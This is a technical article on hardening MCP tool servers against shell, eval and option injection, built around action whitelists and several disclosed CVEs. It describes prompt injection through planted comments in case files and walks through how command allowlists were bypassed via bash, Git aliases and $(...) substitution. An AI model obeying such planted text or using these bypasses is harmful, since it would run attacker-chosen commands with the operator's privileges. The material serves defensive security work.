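# Whitelisting tool actions and keeping model-written text out of shells and eval in tool servers that run commands

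## How text written by a model becomes a running program

A tool server is a program that offers named operations, called tools, to a language model and carries them out on request. Some tools only look things up. Others start programs, such as a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of formal conditions; a flow simulator, which computes how air or water moves through a shape; or a proof checker, which tests each step of a mathematical proof. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, MCP had become the de facto standard by May 2026 and had spread faster than its security model developed.

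A tool server that runs commands lets an engineer ask for a simulation in plain words and leave the technical details to the model. But text written by the model then reaches the part of the computer that starts programs. If any program along the way treats that text as instructions rather than data, anyone who influenced the text can act on the machine with the server's permissions.

### One call from start to finish

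A toy tool, `run_solver(case_name, iterations)`, runs a flow solver on a case, repeating the calculation the given number of times. A case is a folder that holds a shape and its settings.

The user talks to the model inside a host, an application such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. The host connects to the server and sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool in JSON, a text format for structured data. Following the message format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the toy tool's definition looks like this:

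```json
{
  "name": "run_solver",
  "description": "Run the flow solver on a prepared case",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "case_name":  { "type": "string" },
      "iterations": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["case_name", "iterations"]
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` part uses JSON Schema, a standard way to declare which fields a piece of JSON must have and of what type. The host places the definition in the model's context, next to the user's request. If the user asks for 500 iterations on the pipe bend, the model picks the tool and writes the tool arguments:

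```json
{
  "name": "run_solver",
  "arguments": { "case_name": "pipe_bend", "iterations": 500 }
}
```

The host forwards this as a `tools/call` request. The server finds the tool by name and passes the arguments to the handler, the function the server's author wrote for this tool. The handler starts the solver as a new process, waits for it to finish, and sends the output back as text. The host adds the output to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

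MCP specifies the messages in this chain but not what happens inside the handler. In *VIPER-MCP*, a study of flaws in MCP servers, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that the specification standardises the format of a call without enforcing conditions on its meaning, limits on privilege, or a match between a tool's description and its code. The first edition (Model Context Protocol, 2024) and the current one both require servers, in identical words, to validate all tool inputs, but the handler's author has to decide what counts as valid for `case_name`.

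### Why an honest user does not make the arguments safe

The engineer who typed the request may be honest, but the model wrote the arguments, using everything in its context: the request, the tool descriptions, any files it has opened, and the results of earlier calls.

Suppose the case folder came from a public archive, and a comment in its settings file tells any AI assistant that the case runs only under a certain oddly punctuated name. A model that follows the comment will write that name into `case_name`. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text the model reads lead it to act against its user's wishes. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks from a software security foundation, compares it to older injection attacks, with the model as the interpreter and text as the payload. A tool server can add a second interpreter, a shell, which runs the model's argument as a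 command.

Sun and colleagues base their threat model on this route. Their attacker only supplies text that the model will process, and never calls the server or tampers with the messages between host and server. The model selects the tool, fills in arguments of the right type and forwards the harmful value through the ordinary channel.

Hostile text can also reach the handler without misleading the model. If the user asks for a run of every case in a downloaded archive, and one folder has a name full of shell punctuation, the model is right to copy the name exactly. Training models to resist hidden instructions does not help here, since there was no instruction to resist. A model may also make a mistake, such as writing a case name with an apostrophe in it or putting "pipe_bend (coarse mesh)" where the folder name belongs. Apostrophes and brackets both have a meaning in a shell. Usually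 the result is only an error message, but the handler has still passed on text without checking it, and the next such text may run an unintended command.

Tool output also goes back to the model, which widens the problem. A solver's log often repeats text from its input file, so a sentence someone planted in that file can reach the model as the output of a trusted tool. The NSA paper accordingly recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component.

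Two defences can stop a malicious value before it reaches the handler, but neither is reliable. The first is the model, which Sun and colleagues found sometimes rewrites overtly malicious values, though they got past this by refining their prompts over several rounds. The second is the user. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the arguments first. But *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop reading them. Even a careful reader sees only the arguments and not the handler. In bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop, Sun and colleagues found a flaw in a file-writing tool that no one could have spotted from the tool's description, because it arises only where the handler uses the file path.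 Shen and colleagues advise treating model output as untrusted and checking both intent and arguments before a tool runs. That seems right, and only the server can check a value against what the handler will do with it.

### What a type check leaves open

The schema above provides some protection. `iterations` must be an integer, which cannot contain a program, but it still needs an upper limit because a very large value could tie up the machine for a week. `case_name` must be a string, and the schema doesn't restrict what that string contains, so it could be a command or a program.

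The sample tools in the Model Context Protocol specification show how little a schema can restrict an argument. The weather tool takes a `location` of type string, described as "City name or zip code". The description is for the model, and a validator does not enforce it, so a page of shell commands also satisfies the schema. Another sample tool, `execute_sql`, takes a whole database query, which is a program by design, and the schema again requires only a string.

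JSON Schema has stricter keywords. `enum` restricts a string to listed values, `pattern` restricts it to a given form, and `maximum` caps a number. A server that uses these keywords and enforces its published schema closes much of the gap, but no schema can close all of it. aiperceivable's *F7*, which documents an endpoint that tests arguments without running the tool, describes schema validation as purely structural and leaves questions such as whether a city exists to the handler. The NSA paper also recommends checking data against the expected range and the context in which the server will process it. In its example, an attacker manipulates a side parameter of a mathematical interpreter to cause file access, while the mathematical input and output look valid.

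### Three readers that can turn an argument into code

Whether a hostile `case_name` does any harm depends on which program reads it next.

The best-known danger is the shell, a program that reads a line of text as commands and starts other programs. Suppose the handler of `run_solver` joins the solver's name, the case name and the number into one line and passes it to a shell. The shell parses the line by its own grammar, in which a semicolon separates commands, so a case name containing a semicolon can include a second command. This is called shell injection. Microsoft's *MCP05* describes the same fault in a tool that searches log files.

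The handler can avoid the shell by starting the program directly with an argument vector, a list of separate strings. The operating system passes each string to the program intact, so a semicolon in the case name remains part of the name. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-EXEC-01 — Prohibition of Shell Execution* requires every tool that starts a process to use this method.

Model-written text can also become a running program through the evaluator of the server's own programming language. Dynamic evaluation means running a string as program code, as `eval` and `exec` do in Python. The code runs inside the server process, with access to whatever files, network connections and keys that process has. Developers tend to add dynamic evaluation for convenience. Suppose the developer of `run_solver` notices that the model sometimes writes the iteration count as "2 * 250", and so changes the type from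 integer to string and uses `eval` to calculate the product. The tool now accepts any Python expression, including one that starts a process, which the integer type had prevented. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some servers pass raw model-written parameters into functions such as `eval` and `exec` for flexibility or speed.

Even if the handler uses an argument vector and never evaluates text as code, the solver it calls may still treat `case_name` as an option. Many programs do this with any string that begins with a hyphen, and an option may redirect output to another file or load extra code. This is called option injection: the called program reads text meant as data as one of its own options. An argument vector doesn't prevent it, because the program receives the string exactly as the model wrote it.

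Solvers also read input files, which hold the problem and settings as text (engineers call them decks). If the handler writes the case name into such a file, the model can add a line of its own by putting a line break in the name. In a format that holds only numbers and labels, the added line makes the run fail or give a wrong answer, but some formats allow lines that make the solver run code.

This reader is the hardest to find in a review. The advice for checking compliance with the MCP Security Standard rule is to search the source for `os.system`, `shell=True`, `exec(` and `eval(`. That search would catch the other two versions of `run_solver`, but it would find nothing in a server that writes an ordinary text file for a solver with a programmable input format.

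### Permission rather than exclusion

An author can protect `case_name` with either a denylist or a whitelist, which many sources call an "allowlist". A denylist forbids certain input, such as semicolons, quotation marks or a leading hyphen, and permits everything else. A whitelist permits only what is on it, for instance the names of the twelve cases that exist on the machine.

Saltzer and Schroeder made the case for whitelisting in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles for controlling access to stored information, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They assume that designers will make mistakes. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something that should be allowed, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of exclusions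 tends to allow something that should be blocked, which may never be noticed in normal use.

If the toy tool's author leaves a case off the whitelist, the first engineer who wants it gets an error and complains. A character missing from the denylist is harder to notice, because every legitimate run still works and the tests pass, so the hole stays until somebody looks for it. A wrong refusal does even less harm when the caller is a model. MCP servers return validation failures as tool results so that the model can correct itself and try again, and an error that lists the twelve permitted names will often be enough.

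A whitelist also lets the handler use `case_name` only as a key to look up a folder path in a table, and give the solver that stored path. This is stronger than checking the model's string, because the solver never receives it.

The schema rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contain a small case of the same choice. For a tool without parameters, a plain object declaration lets callers add any fields, and the MCP document recommends the variant that accepts only an empty object.

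Two more of the 1975 principles matter for tool servers. Complete mediation requires a check on every access. This has become more pressing since July 2026, when a revision of MCP removed the opening handshake and the session, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A handler cannot rely on a check that an earlier call passed. Least privilege requires that each program run with the fewest rights its job needs, which limits the damage when a check fails. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles serve best as warnings, and that a design that breaks one needs a careful review to show that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

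### The three design rules

Applied to servers that run programs, these ideas give three rules:

1. The server offers only a fixed list of actions.
2. No text written by the model reaches a shell or an evaluator.
3. A server that cannot keep those two rules gets the security its operator would apply after handing the model a shell.

The fixed list in the opening rule is an action whitelist. Each entry is a whole operation with typed parameters, such as "run this solver on one of these cases", rather than the name of a program that the model may start with its own arguments. Saltzer and Schroeder described a closely related idea, the protected subsystem, which is a collection of programs and data that outsiders can enter only at designated points.

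The ban on shells and evaluators clearly covers `os.system` and `eval`. Input files require judgement, because a solver whose file format can run code is effectively an evaluator. Whoever writes the server has to understand the solver to tell whether the server follows the rule.

The last rule exists because some useful servers are designed to break the others. A simulator server with a tool that runs any script the model writes has an arbitrary-execution surface, an interface that lets a caller run any code on the machine. Sun and colleagues do not count such a tool as vulnerable, since its purpose is to run arbitrary commands. There is no bug to fix, so the limits have to come from outside the server's code.

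Those limits form a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a process can read, write and reach. The NSA paper lists AppContainers on Windows, and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux, as ways to isolate each tool. A sandbox applies its limits regardless of the text that caused the trouble, so it also helps when that text reaches a program the author overlooked. But it gives hostile code the same permissions as legitimate code. The solver needs to write to its case folder, so hostile code inside the sandbox can write there too, and the engineer may get back a result that an attacker chose.

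## Tool arguments pasted into shell commands

The template `@akoskm/create-mcp-server-stdio` is a small working MCP server for developers to copy and extend. One of its sample tools, `which-app-on-port`, finds out which program is using a network port. It runs the Unix command `lsof` to get the ID of the process that has the port open, then `ps` to get that process's name. In September 2025 Liran Tal disclosed that the tool was open to shell injection, and the flaw was registered as CVE-2025-54994. OSV's vulnerability entry, *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

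Without its error handling, the code comes down to this:

```js
server.tool("which-app-on-port", { port: z.number() }, async ({ port }) => {
  exec(`lsof -t -i tcp:${port}`, (error, pidStdout) => {
    const pid = pidStdout.trim();
    exec(`ps -p ${pid} -o comm=`, /* return the name */);
  });
});
```

The `${port}` part inserts the tool argument into the text around it. The finished string goes to `exec`, which, according to the documentation of Node.js, starts a shell and runs the command inside it. (Python's function of the same name runs Python code instead.)

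### How a shell splits the line

If the port is 3000, the shell receives the line `lsof -t -i tcp:3000`. It splits the line into words at the spaces and interprets any special characters. A semicolon, a line break, `|` or `&` ends one command, and whatever follows starts the next. A dollar sign marks text to replace. `$HOME` becomes the path of the user's home folder, and `$(...)` becomes the output of the command inside the brackets, which the shell runs first. Quotation marks switch off some or all of these meanings. The first word of each resulting command is the program to start, and the remaining words are its arguments. The `lsof` line has no special characters, so the shell starts `lsof` with three arguments.

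Now suppose the argument is the text `3000; another_program`. The server builds this line:

```
lsof -t -i tcp:3000; another_program
```

The shell ends the first command at the semicolon and runs `lsof` as before, then starts `another_program` with the server's permissions. It cannot separate the argument from the developer's text because it receives both in a single string, with nothing marking the boundary between them.

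In the published template, text like that should never reach `exec`. The declaration `z.number()`, from the validation library Zod, accepts only numbers, and a JavaScript number converted to text can't contain a semicolon. The OSV entry leaves this out. The finder's account, Node.js Security's *Command Injection Vulnerability in Create MCP Server STDIO Tool*, lists type coercion and "potential validation bypasses" as ways around the check but demonstrates neither. A score of 9.3 therefore looks too high for this tool. The pattern is still dangerous because people copy templates. A developer who adapts the tool to take a file name will change the type to a string, which removes the only protection.

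The second `exec` call has no type check, and it can fail even without an attacker. If a browser is connected to the server on port 3000, `lsof` finds two processes and prints their IDs on separate lines. `trim` removes only the line break at the end, so the one between the IDs ends up in the `ps` command. The shell treats that line break as the end of the command, so it runs `ps` on the first ID and then tries to run the second ID as a program. No such program exists, and the user gets a confusing error.

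### A file-writing tool that runs commands as root

The flaw in bytebot has the same cause, and nobody could see it from the tool's description. `computer_write_file`, one of bytebot's 16 tools, takes a destination path and the contents of the file. The contents arrive in Base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits, `+`, `/` and `=`, none of which separates shell commands, but the path arrives as ordinary text. According to Sun and colleagues, the handler inserts the path into shell commands that begin with `sudo` and passes them to `exec` without validating or escaping it.

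`sudo` runs a command as root, the administrator account. It applies only to the command that directly follows it, so a command injected after a semicolon would start with the server's ordinary rights. But the server can evidently use `sudo` without a password, and so can an injected command. Sun and colleagues injected a command with its own `sudo` and gained full root access inside the container, the isolated environment in which bytebot runs.

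NVD's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026), the entry for this flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, appeared on 21 July 2026 and lists a September 2025 version of the code as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026) lists the same version as the fix. The two records contradict each other and neither lists another fix, so an operator can't tell from them which version is safe.

OWASP files flaws of this kind under MCP05:2025, "Command Injection & Execution", in its list of MCP risks, which is still in beta. The category covers system commands, shell scripts, API calls and code snippets that an AI agent builds and runs from untrusted input without proper validation. In the template and in bytebot, though, the agent supplies only one value and the handler builds and runs the command, so a reviewer has to read the handler.

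### Starting the program without a shell

Version 0.0.13 of the template repaired the flaw. The patch lines that SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54994* reproduces replace `exec` with `execFile`, a Node function that takes the program and its arguments separately and starts the program directly. Node.js Security's suggested repair adds two checks. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```js
if (!Number.isInteger(port) || port < 1 || port > 65535)
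  throw new Error("Invalid port number");

const { stdout } =
  await execFileAsync("lsof", ["-t", "-i", `tcp:${port}`]);
const pid = stdout.trim();
if (!/^\d+$/.test(pid))
  throw new Error("Invalid process ID returned");

await execFileAsync("ps", ["-p", pid, "-o", "comm="]);
```

The range check rejects numbers that can't be ports. The second check accepts only digits, so two process IDs separated by a line break now cause a clear error before `ps` starts.

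In Python the first call would be:

```python
subprocess.run(["lsof", "-t", "-i", f"tcp:{port}"],
               shell=False, capture_output=True, text=True)
```

`shell=False` is the default, but writing it out shows a reviewer that the author made the choice on purpose.

On Unix, both versions always start the program named in the code and pass it each item in the list as exactly one argument, whatever characters the item contains. No shell reads the text, so a semicolon can't begin a second command and a dollar sign can't trigger a replacement. *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* compares this to parameterised database queries, which send the query and the user's values separately.

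The guarantee covers only the launch of the program. If the program is a launcher script that pastes its arguments into a new command line, the flaw returns. A bytebot repaired this way could still write a file anywhere on the system as root, because the path would still come from the model. The handler would also need to restrict the path to permitted folders.

Small changes to the call can also remove the guarantee. Unsanitised input to `execFile` becomes dangerous again when the `shell` option is on, according to the documentation for Bun, another JavaScript runtime. In Python, some developers pass a list but also set `shell=True`. On Unix, the shell then runs the first item as a command line and takes the other items as its own arguments. Eryk Sun (2017) showed this with a short example in *Explain why it is recommended to pass args as a string*. A reviewer who sees a list therefore still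 has to check the `shell` setting.

Windows is a further exception, because it may itself start a shell when the program is a `.bat` or `.cmd` file, and that shell then parses the arguments, as zooba pointed out in *subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception*. Python's documentation used to promise that `subprocess` "will never implicitly call a system shell", a passage quoted by aldwinaldwin (2019) in *Message347255*. Python's security reviewers concluded that the library couldn't safely detect and handle the case, and the documentation was later edited to promise only that the library "will not implicitly choose to call" a shell. Node.js' *Child process* notes that `execFile` can't launch such files by itself on Windows, which may tempt a developer to turn on the `shell` option. This matters for solvers because some engineering programs come with a `.bat` launcher.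 A safer handler starts the `.exe` file behind the launcher.

A server that never needs a shell can run on a machine without one. Microsoft recommends distroless containers, which leave out shell utilities. If the container has no shell at all, an overlooked `exec` call fails.

### Why quoting and stripping are weaker

Quoting still runs the command through a shell, but is meant to make the shell treat the argument as one plain word. Python's `shlex.quote` wraps the text in single quotes, where no character has a special meaning to a Unix shell. It also escapes any single quote in the text so the text can't end the quoted part early. This works on a Unix shell if the developer uses it every time.

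Developers who add quotation marks by hand often choose double quotes, but the shell still interprets dollar signs inside them. An example in Node.js's *Child Process* shows the shell replacing `$HOME` inside a double-quoted sentence. A quotation mark in the argument can also end the quoted string early. The path that Sun and colleagues used against bytebot has a quotation mark just before its semicolon, which suggests that the handler had put the path in double quotes.

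The right way to quote also depends on the shell. The Python bug report *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS* describes a call that uses `shlex.quote` as intended and still lets the argument start the Windows calculator. A later change, *bpo-40932*, added a warning to the documentation. The function is hard to fix for Windows because `cmd.exe`, the Windows shell, has its own rules, and Eryk Sun found no way to escape a percent sign on its command line.

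Even on Unix, the developer has to quote an argument everywhere it enters a command, and twice if the command passes through two shells. A missing call to `shlex.quote` is easy to overlook because ordinary names work without it. Passing the arguments as a vector, without a shell, removes the need for quoting.

Stripping special characters, or rejecting any argument that contains them, amounts to a denylist and is weaker still. An attack doesn't need a semicolon, the character many developers think of first. The Framelink Figma server, which fetches design files, placed a file key from the model in a command line for `curl`, a download program. The sample attack in Koi's *Command Injection Flaw in Framelink Figma MCP Server* uses `$(...)` instead of a separator. Longer lists have gaps too. SentinelOne's page on the template flaw, which is labeled as AI-generated, lists about 16 characters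 to reject in a port number but omits the line break. The page also suggests accepting only one to five digits, which would make the list unnecessary.

Stripping characters can also change what the user asked for. If the machine has one case called `R&D` and another called `RD`, a handler that deletes the ampersand will run the wrong simulation when asked for `R&D` and report success. Refusing the name avoids that mistake, but it also blocks a legitimate case that an argument vector would have handled correctly.

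Some operators put an automatic filter in front of the server to look for suspicious requests. Microsoft recommends such a filter but says operators should not rely on it as the main protection against command injection.

### Arguments that the program reads as options

Anthropic's reference Git server, `mcp-server-git`, had a flaw that could be exploited without a shell. The server lets a model use Git, which keeps the history of a project's files. Its `git_diff` tool takes the name of a version, such as a branch, and shows what has changed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed the model's argument straight to the `git` program, which read an argument beginning with a dash as an option. One `git diff` option writes the result to a file instead of displaying it, so a tool meant only for reading could overwrite any file the server had permission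 to change.

The MITRE record (2025) lists this as CWE-88, argument injection, while the bytebot flaw is CWE-78, operating-system command injection. The difference matters for the repair because an argument vector does not stop option injection. Quoting doesn't either, because the shell removes the quotation marks before `git` receives the argument.

The damage depends on which options the program has. *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* gives the example of `find`, a program that searches for files. Its options can read and write arbitrary files, so passing a user's text to it through `execFile` could still let an attacker take over the system completely. This risk is easy to miss. In an example from Snyk, a security company, the repaired tool passes a package name to `npm view` as a separate argument, so a name containing a semicolon just fails. But the code doesn't block a name that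 begins with a dash, which `npm` will still read as an option. Snyk also advises checking names against a whitelist, and the handler needs both that check and `execFile`.

#### The double-dash marker

Many command-line programs accept `--` as a marker for the end of the options and treat everything after it as plain data. To delete a file called `-old`, a user can type `rm -- -old`. OSV recommends the marker for the server template, in addition to `execFile`. In a handler it is one more fixed item in the list, placed before the model's value:

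```python
subprocess.run(["solver", "--", case_name], shell=False)
```

The `--` marker works only if the program supports it, and home-made solvers often read their arguments with a few lines of code that don't. `find` treats arguments that start with a dash as search instructions even after the marker. In `git diff` and `git checkout`, `--` separates versions from file names, so `git diff -- main` looks for changes in a file called `main` and ignores the branch of that name. Newer versions of Git have a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, for this reason.

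The `--` marker also doesn't belong between an option and its value. In `which-app-on-port`, the port follows `-i` and the process number follows `-p`, so OSV's advice about `--` doesn't apply to the tool it accompanies. The fixed text `tcp:` before the port already keeps that item from beginning with a dash, and handlers can use fixed text the same way elsewhere. If a program accepts the form `--case=NAME`, the handler can put the option and value in one list item, and the program will not mistake the value for a separate option. For a file in the current folder, the handler can add `./` before the name.

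#### Refusing a leading dash

Anthropic's fix, in version 2025.12.18, uses two checks instead of a marker. The server rejects any argument that begins with a dash, then confirms with Git that any other argument refers to an existing version. It runs the command only if both checks pass. Besides blocking options, the second check limits the model to versions in the project, which is close to a whitelist that nobody has to maintain.

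Where the server has no such source of valid names, a pattern can do part of the work. For the toy tool `run_solver`, the schema could say:

```json
"case_name": {
  "type": "string",
  "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9_-]{0,63}$"
}
```

The name must begin with a letter or digit, followed by up to 63 more characters, which may include dashes and underscores. The pattern also excludes spaces, slashes and every shell character mentioned above, without the author having to think of each one.

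The `^` and `$` anchors tie the pattern to the start and end of the string. Without them, JSON Schema accepts any string that contains a match somewhere, so a leading dash would pass. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so a handler that repeats the check should use `re.fullmatch`.

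## A whitelist of programs that still allowed any command

In the port template and in bytebot, the developer wrote the command and the model filled in one value. The server `mcp-shell`, by the developer sonirico, let the model write the whole command and pass it as a single string to the server's only tool, `shell_exec`. The server differed from a plain shell by running a check before the program started, which the project advertised as "secure mode".

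On 25 August 2026, three advisories described commands that got past this check or were never subjected to it. The flaws affect every version from 0.1.0 to 0.5.0, and version 0.6.0 fixes them. OSV's *CVE-2026-55580* (2026), on the missing check, gives a severity of 8.6 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-55581* (2026), on bash, and OSV's *CVE-2026-55582* (2026), on Git, both give 8.4 on an older version of the scale. In January, MITRE's *CVE-2025-61489* (2026) had already recorded a command injection in `shell_exec`, but its description doesn't explain how the injection worked.

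### No settings file, no check

The server read its security settings from a file whose location the operator had to put in an environment variable. If the variable wasn't set, the server still started and ran every command it received. The instructions for installing from source did not include setting this variable, so anyone who followed them gave the model an unrestricted shell.

The project's README at the time, which a directory of servers lists as *MCP Shell*, stated that security was off by default and that this was dangerous outside local development. But the server worked without the settings file, so operators had little reason to read that far.

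The advisory, which Kodem's *CVE-2026-55580* reproduces, also describes the README's sample configuration for MCP clients as unprotected. That looks like a mistake, at least for the sample in the directory's copy, because that sample starts the project's Docker image, which had secure mode on according to OSV's record of the Git flaw.

### What secure mode checked

Secure mode avoided the mistake in the port template because it never passed the model's text to a shell. The server split the command at spaces and compared the first word with a list of permitted programs. It also searched the text for characters such as semicolons, pipes and dollar signs. If the command passed both tests, the server started the program with an argument vector. The README's recommended list was Git and five small utilities, including `cat`, `grep` and `find`.

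According to the README, this mode "Blocks injection." It did stop a second command after a semicolon, but it had no rules for the arguments of permitted programs unless the operator wrote some. The list in the Docker image also included two programs designed to run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-55581 Detail* (2026) records that bash was on the list, and Python was too, according to the advisory on Kodem's page.

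Bash is a shell whose `-c` option makes it run the next argument as a command. The first word was permitted and the text contained no forbidden characters, so the server started bash, which then ran whatever program the model had named. NVD's entry describes this as running arbitrary commands, which slightly overstates what one such call could do. The server split the text at every space, so bash took only one word as its command and ran that program without arguments. But bash and Python also run script files, and a project the user has downloaded may well contain a script, whose contents the server doesn't check.

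The advisory's demonstration of the bash flaw imitates the server's code in Python, and its sample command contains a semicolon, which the real filter would have rejected. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55581* has a more convincing example, which sends a one-word command to the actual Docker image.

Git is less obviously dangerous, but it gave an attacker more control. It lets the caller change any configuration setting for a single run, including aliases, which define new Git commands. If an alias's definition begins with an exclamation mark, Git runs the rest through a shell, and the filter did not forbid exclamation marks. As SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55582* explains, Git also passes any remaining words to the aliased command, so an attacker could choose both a program and its arguments. The README's recommended list also included Git, so operators who had carefully written their own settings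 file could have the same vulnerability.

#### The sandbox as an answer

The maintainer seems to have suggested a sandbox as the remedy, because an addendum to the advisory, dated 3 May 2026, argues against it. The reporter argues that operators who follow the README don't know they need a sandbox, and that the model can still read any keys stored in the sandbox, use its network connection and change the working files. Both points are right, and the built-in settings did need repair. But an operator who wants `shell_exec` still needs a sandbox, since no other limit remains.

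The maintainer had also raised the idea of unpacking a bash command so the check could examine the command inside it. The reporter thought this would fix the bash problem but do nothing for servers with the check switched off. It also wouldn't help with a script file, because the commands in the file don't appear in the text being checked. Analysts of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its user's computer, found that the text of a command does not reliably show what it will do.

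### What version 0.6.0 changed

Version 0.6.0 turned the check on by default and removed bash and Git from the built-in list. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55580*, the list now contains six programs for reading files and folders: `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `head` and `tail`. The release also added the exclamation mark to the forbidden characters. The server now logs a warning at startup if the operator puts a shell back on the list, and an operator who wants an unrestricted server has to set a variable with "unsafe" in its name.

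These changes close the three reported holes but keep the same design. For example, `find` can also delete the files it finds. The option for this contains no special characters, and SecureLayer7 mentions no rule against it. The new check for shells has similar gaps. It refuses a call if the program is one of six known shells and any argument equals `-c`. But bash lets `-c` be combined with other single-letter options in one argument, and it can run a script file without any option. The list of six also leaves out Python.

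A later redesign stopped checking command strings. The current README, also titled *MCP Shell*, lists 18 tools that are always available in secure mode, including `read_file`, `grep` and `git_log`. Each has its own parameters, and the server builds the argument vector itself. Ten more tools, which write files or change the Git project, appear only if the operator turns them on. `shell_exec` still exists, but only in the unrestricted mode, where it is the only tool and has no checks. The operator therefore chooses between fixed actions and an open shell, without the option of a partly restricted shell that looks safer than it is.

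The settings no longer include the old lists of permitted programs and forbidden patterns. If a settings file still contains one, the server won't start and its error message names the outdated entry. This is less convenient for users than ignoring the entry, but it keeps them from relying on a rule that no longer has any effect.

### Four levels of precision

A whitelist can describe what it permits more or less exactly. Take a read-only Git tool with two actions, one to show which files have changed and one to show the recent history. The author could write its whitelist at any of these levels:

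```
program name          git
subcommand            git status
                      git log
permitted options     git status   with --short
                      git log      with --oneline, --max-count
complete invocation   git status --short
                      git log --oneline --max-count=<1 to 200>
```

#### Program name

A whitelist entry for `git` stops the model from starting other programs directly. It needs almost no maintenance, because it stays correct however Git changes. But it permits everything Git can do, including deleting uncommitted work, sending the project to another computer and starting other programs through an alias, so this level of whitelisting can't keep a tool read-only.

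#### Subcommand

Allowing only `git status` and `git log` excludes commands that save, delete or send data. It also stops the alias attack if the server requires the subcommand to come directly after `git`, with no settings in between. But the model can still overwrite files, because the `git diff` option that writes to a file also works with `git log`.

Maintaining the whitelist now takes some knowledge of Git, because a subcommand's name doesn't show whether it only reads. The default list in Docs.rs' *shell-mcp 0.1.1*, the documentation of another command server, specifies some commands by subcommand, permitting `git status`, `log`, `diff`, `show` and `branch`. `git branch` lists a project's branches when used alone, but creates a new one when followed by a name. The list also includes `env`, which prints the environment variables when used alone, but starts another program if its arguments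 name one. To keep entries like these read-only, the server must also restrict their arguments.

#### Permitted options

If the server accepts only the options `--oneline` and `--max-count` after `git log`, it excludes the option that writes to a file, along with any option that a future version of Git may add. The server's author has to read the documentation of each allowed option once and specify which options take a value. The server may also reject harmless variations, such as `-n 5` for `--max-count=5`. Everything that isn't an option is still unrestricted, including the value of `--max-count`, which might be ten million, and any version or file names after it.

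A whitelist has to specify which flags are permitted for each command. `cli-mcp-server`, which runs command lines for a model, instead keeps one list of permitted commands and a separate list of permitted flags. According to *CLI MCP Server*, the default commands are `ls`, `cat` and `pwd`, and the default flags are `-l`, `-a` and `--help`. This works well for three simple commands, but every permitted flag applies to every permitted command. If an operator adds `grep` and `sed`, and permits `-i` so that `grep` can ignore case, the model can also use `-i` with `sed` to edit files in place. A flag list also doesn't restrict arguments that aren't flags, so if `git` is on the command list, the flag list can't block `git push`.

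Both lists accept the value `all`, which removes the restriction. Another setting permits shell operators such as pipes. It is off by default and in the sample settings in PyPI's *cli-mcp-server*. VulnCheck's *cli-mcp-server 0.2.5 Command Allowlist Bypass via Shell Substitution* reports that when this setting is on, text in the `$(...)` form can start programs that aren't on the command list. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85660* (2026) dates the record to 4 September 2026 and gives a severity of 9.2. That score applies only to server operators who changed the setting, but they may well have believed that the command list still protected them.

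#### Complete invocation

At the most precise level, the author writes the whole command and leaves typed slots for the values that may vary:

```python
GIT = ["/usr/bin/git", "--no-pager", "-c", "core.fsmonitor=false"]

def git_status():
    return run(GIT + ["status", "--short"])

def git_log(max_count: int):
    if not 1 <= max_count <= 200:
        raise ValueError("max_count must be from 1 to 200")
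    return run(GIT + ["log", "--oneline", f"--max-count={max_count}"])
```

Here `run` starts the program without a shell, in a folder the operator chose. The model can produce only 201 different command lines, one for the status and 200 for the history. The `-c` in the opening line is the Git option that the alias attack uses, but here only the code's author can use it.

The drawback is that each new feature needs new code. If an engineer wants the history of one file, the server's author has to add a slot for a path and make sure the path stays inside the project. A slot for a version name needs protection against option injection. The redesigned `mcp-shell` rejects version names that begin with a dash and places the others after `--end-of-options`. Its `git_log` tool has nine slots. Mithril, a project that replaces the shell for coding agents, has about 160 tools, according to its GitHub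 page. Somebody has to write and test each tool, and the definitions take up room in the model's context. The work is small for a server with ten actions or fewer.

Even a fixed command can do something unexpected, because programs read more than their arguments. Git reads settings from the project folder, and some of them name programs for Git to start. One of these, `core.fsmonitor`, can take effect during a plain `git status`, so the code above switches it off. Cloning a project doesn't copy these settings, but a downloaded archive can contain them. `mcp-shell` switches off several of them, ignores settings files outside the project and gives Git a nearly empty environment. But Git has other settings that can start programs, such as those for filters that convert files, so a server that has to open projects from strangers should also run Git in a sandbox. Solver input files raise the same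 problem, which an action whitelist for a simulator has to deal with.

Two actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, so the author of a whitelist needs to review the entries in combination as well as one by one. `mcp-shell` lets the operator define scripts, which the model can start by name but can't alter. One of the README's examples runs the tests of a Go project. Tests are programs, so if the operator also lets the model write files, the model can put any code in a test and run it. Both features are off by default.

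### Whitelists and denylists in practice

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that people would quickly notice a mistake in a whitelist. The mistakes in `mcp-shell`'s whitelist went unnoticed because they were entries that permitted too much. An entry for bash, for example, never blocks anything a user wants. The argument holds when each entry permits one narrow thing, and weakens as entries get broader.

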